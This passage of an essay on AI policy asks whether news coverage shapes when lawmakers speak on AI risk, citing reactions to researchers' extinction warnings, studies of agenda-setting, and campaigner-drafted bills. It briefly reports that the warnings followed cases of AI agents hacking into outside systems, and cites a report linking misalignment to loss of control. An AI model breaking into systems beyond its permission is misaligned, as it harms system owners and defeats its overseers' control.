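The response to Coxon's resignation is the best evidence that news influences when lawmakers speak. Within three days of his announcement, several members of Congress had called for action, according to *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked for a special session on AI.

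None of these remarks identifies a cause of the danger. "Catastrophic" describes its size, and a special session could address it whatever the cause. President Trump said he was worried about what would happen if the United States lost the AI race, not about extinction, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The race was also the theme of one of the stories Schiff and Schiff emailed to state legislators five years earlier, and one of the three themes Leach found in the Senate hearings.

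Even here, the press may not have been the main channel. Coxon and Hubinger posted their warnings on X, where Kelly and Luna responded, so the lawmakers could have read the posts directly. Reuters also noted that the warnings followed cases of AI agents hacking into outside systems. The warnings might simply have prompted a senator who was already alarmed by those hacks to speak.

### Why a quotation can't settle it

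Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 members of a parliament first come across the extinction statement in a newspaper and 40 others in a campaigner's briefing. Half of each group later quote it in a speech. The official record then contains 40 similar speeches, and a researcher who attributed them all to the press would overstate its influence twofold. Some members would also have come across the statement in both places, and might have quoted it even if they had seen it in only one.

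Laws are even harder to trace to a particular explanation, because many people vote for the same text for different reasons. Campaigners sometimes write the text. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills of this kind rarely become law.

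Experts also speak to governments directly. Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement, testified at one of the Senate hearings that Leach studied, and helped lead the drafting of the EU code's safety section. He also chairs *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which advises governments that misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Journalists interviewed Bengio too, so a lawmaker and a newspaper could easily have given the same explanation because both got it from him.

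Researchers can learn something about influence by looking at who raised a subject first. *Bottom Up?* did this for politics in general, using more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 to study what American state legislators pay attention to. According to PoliSciData's summary, legislators reliably followed Congress and their own constituents, while regional media had a more moderate effect. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) concluded that experts mainly drove the early American agenda and that the public did little to direct attention to AI's social and ethical implications. His data predate ChatGPT, so the public may matter more now that most people have heard of AI.

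An incident can alarm politicians even when the news gives it little prominence. After the OpenAI hack of July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on London politicians worried about AI as a security threat. One of them, Berger, wanted urgent action and global regulation, and complained of having to scroll far down the news to find any report of the attack.
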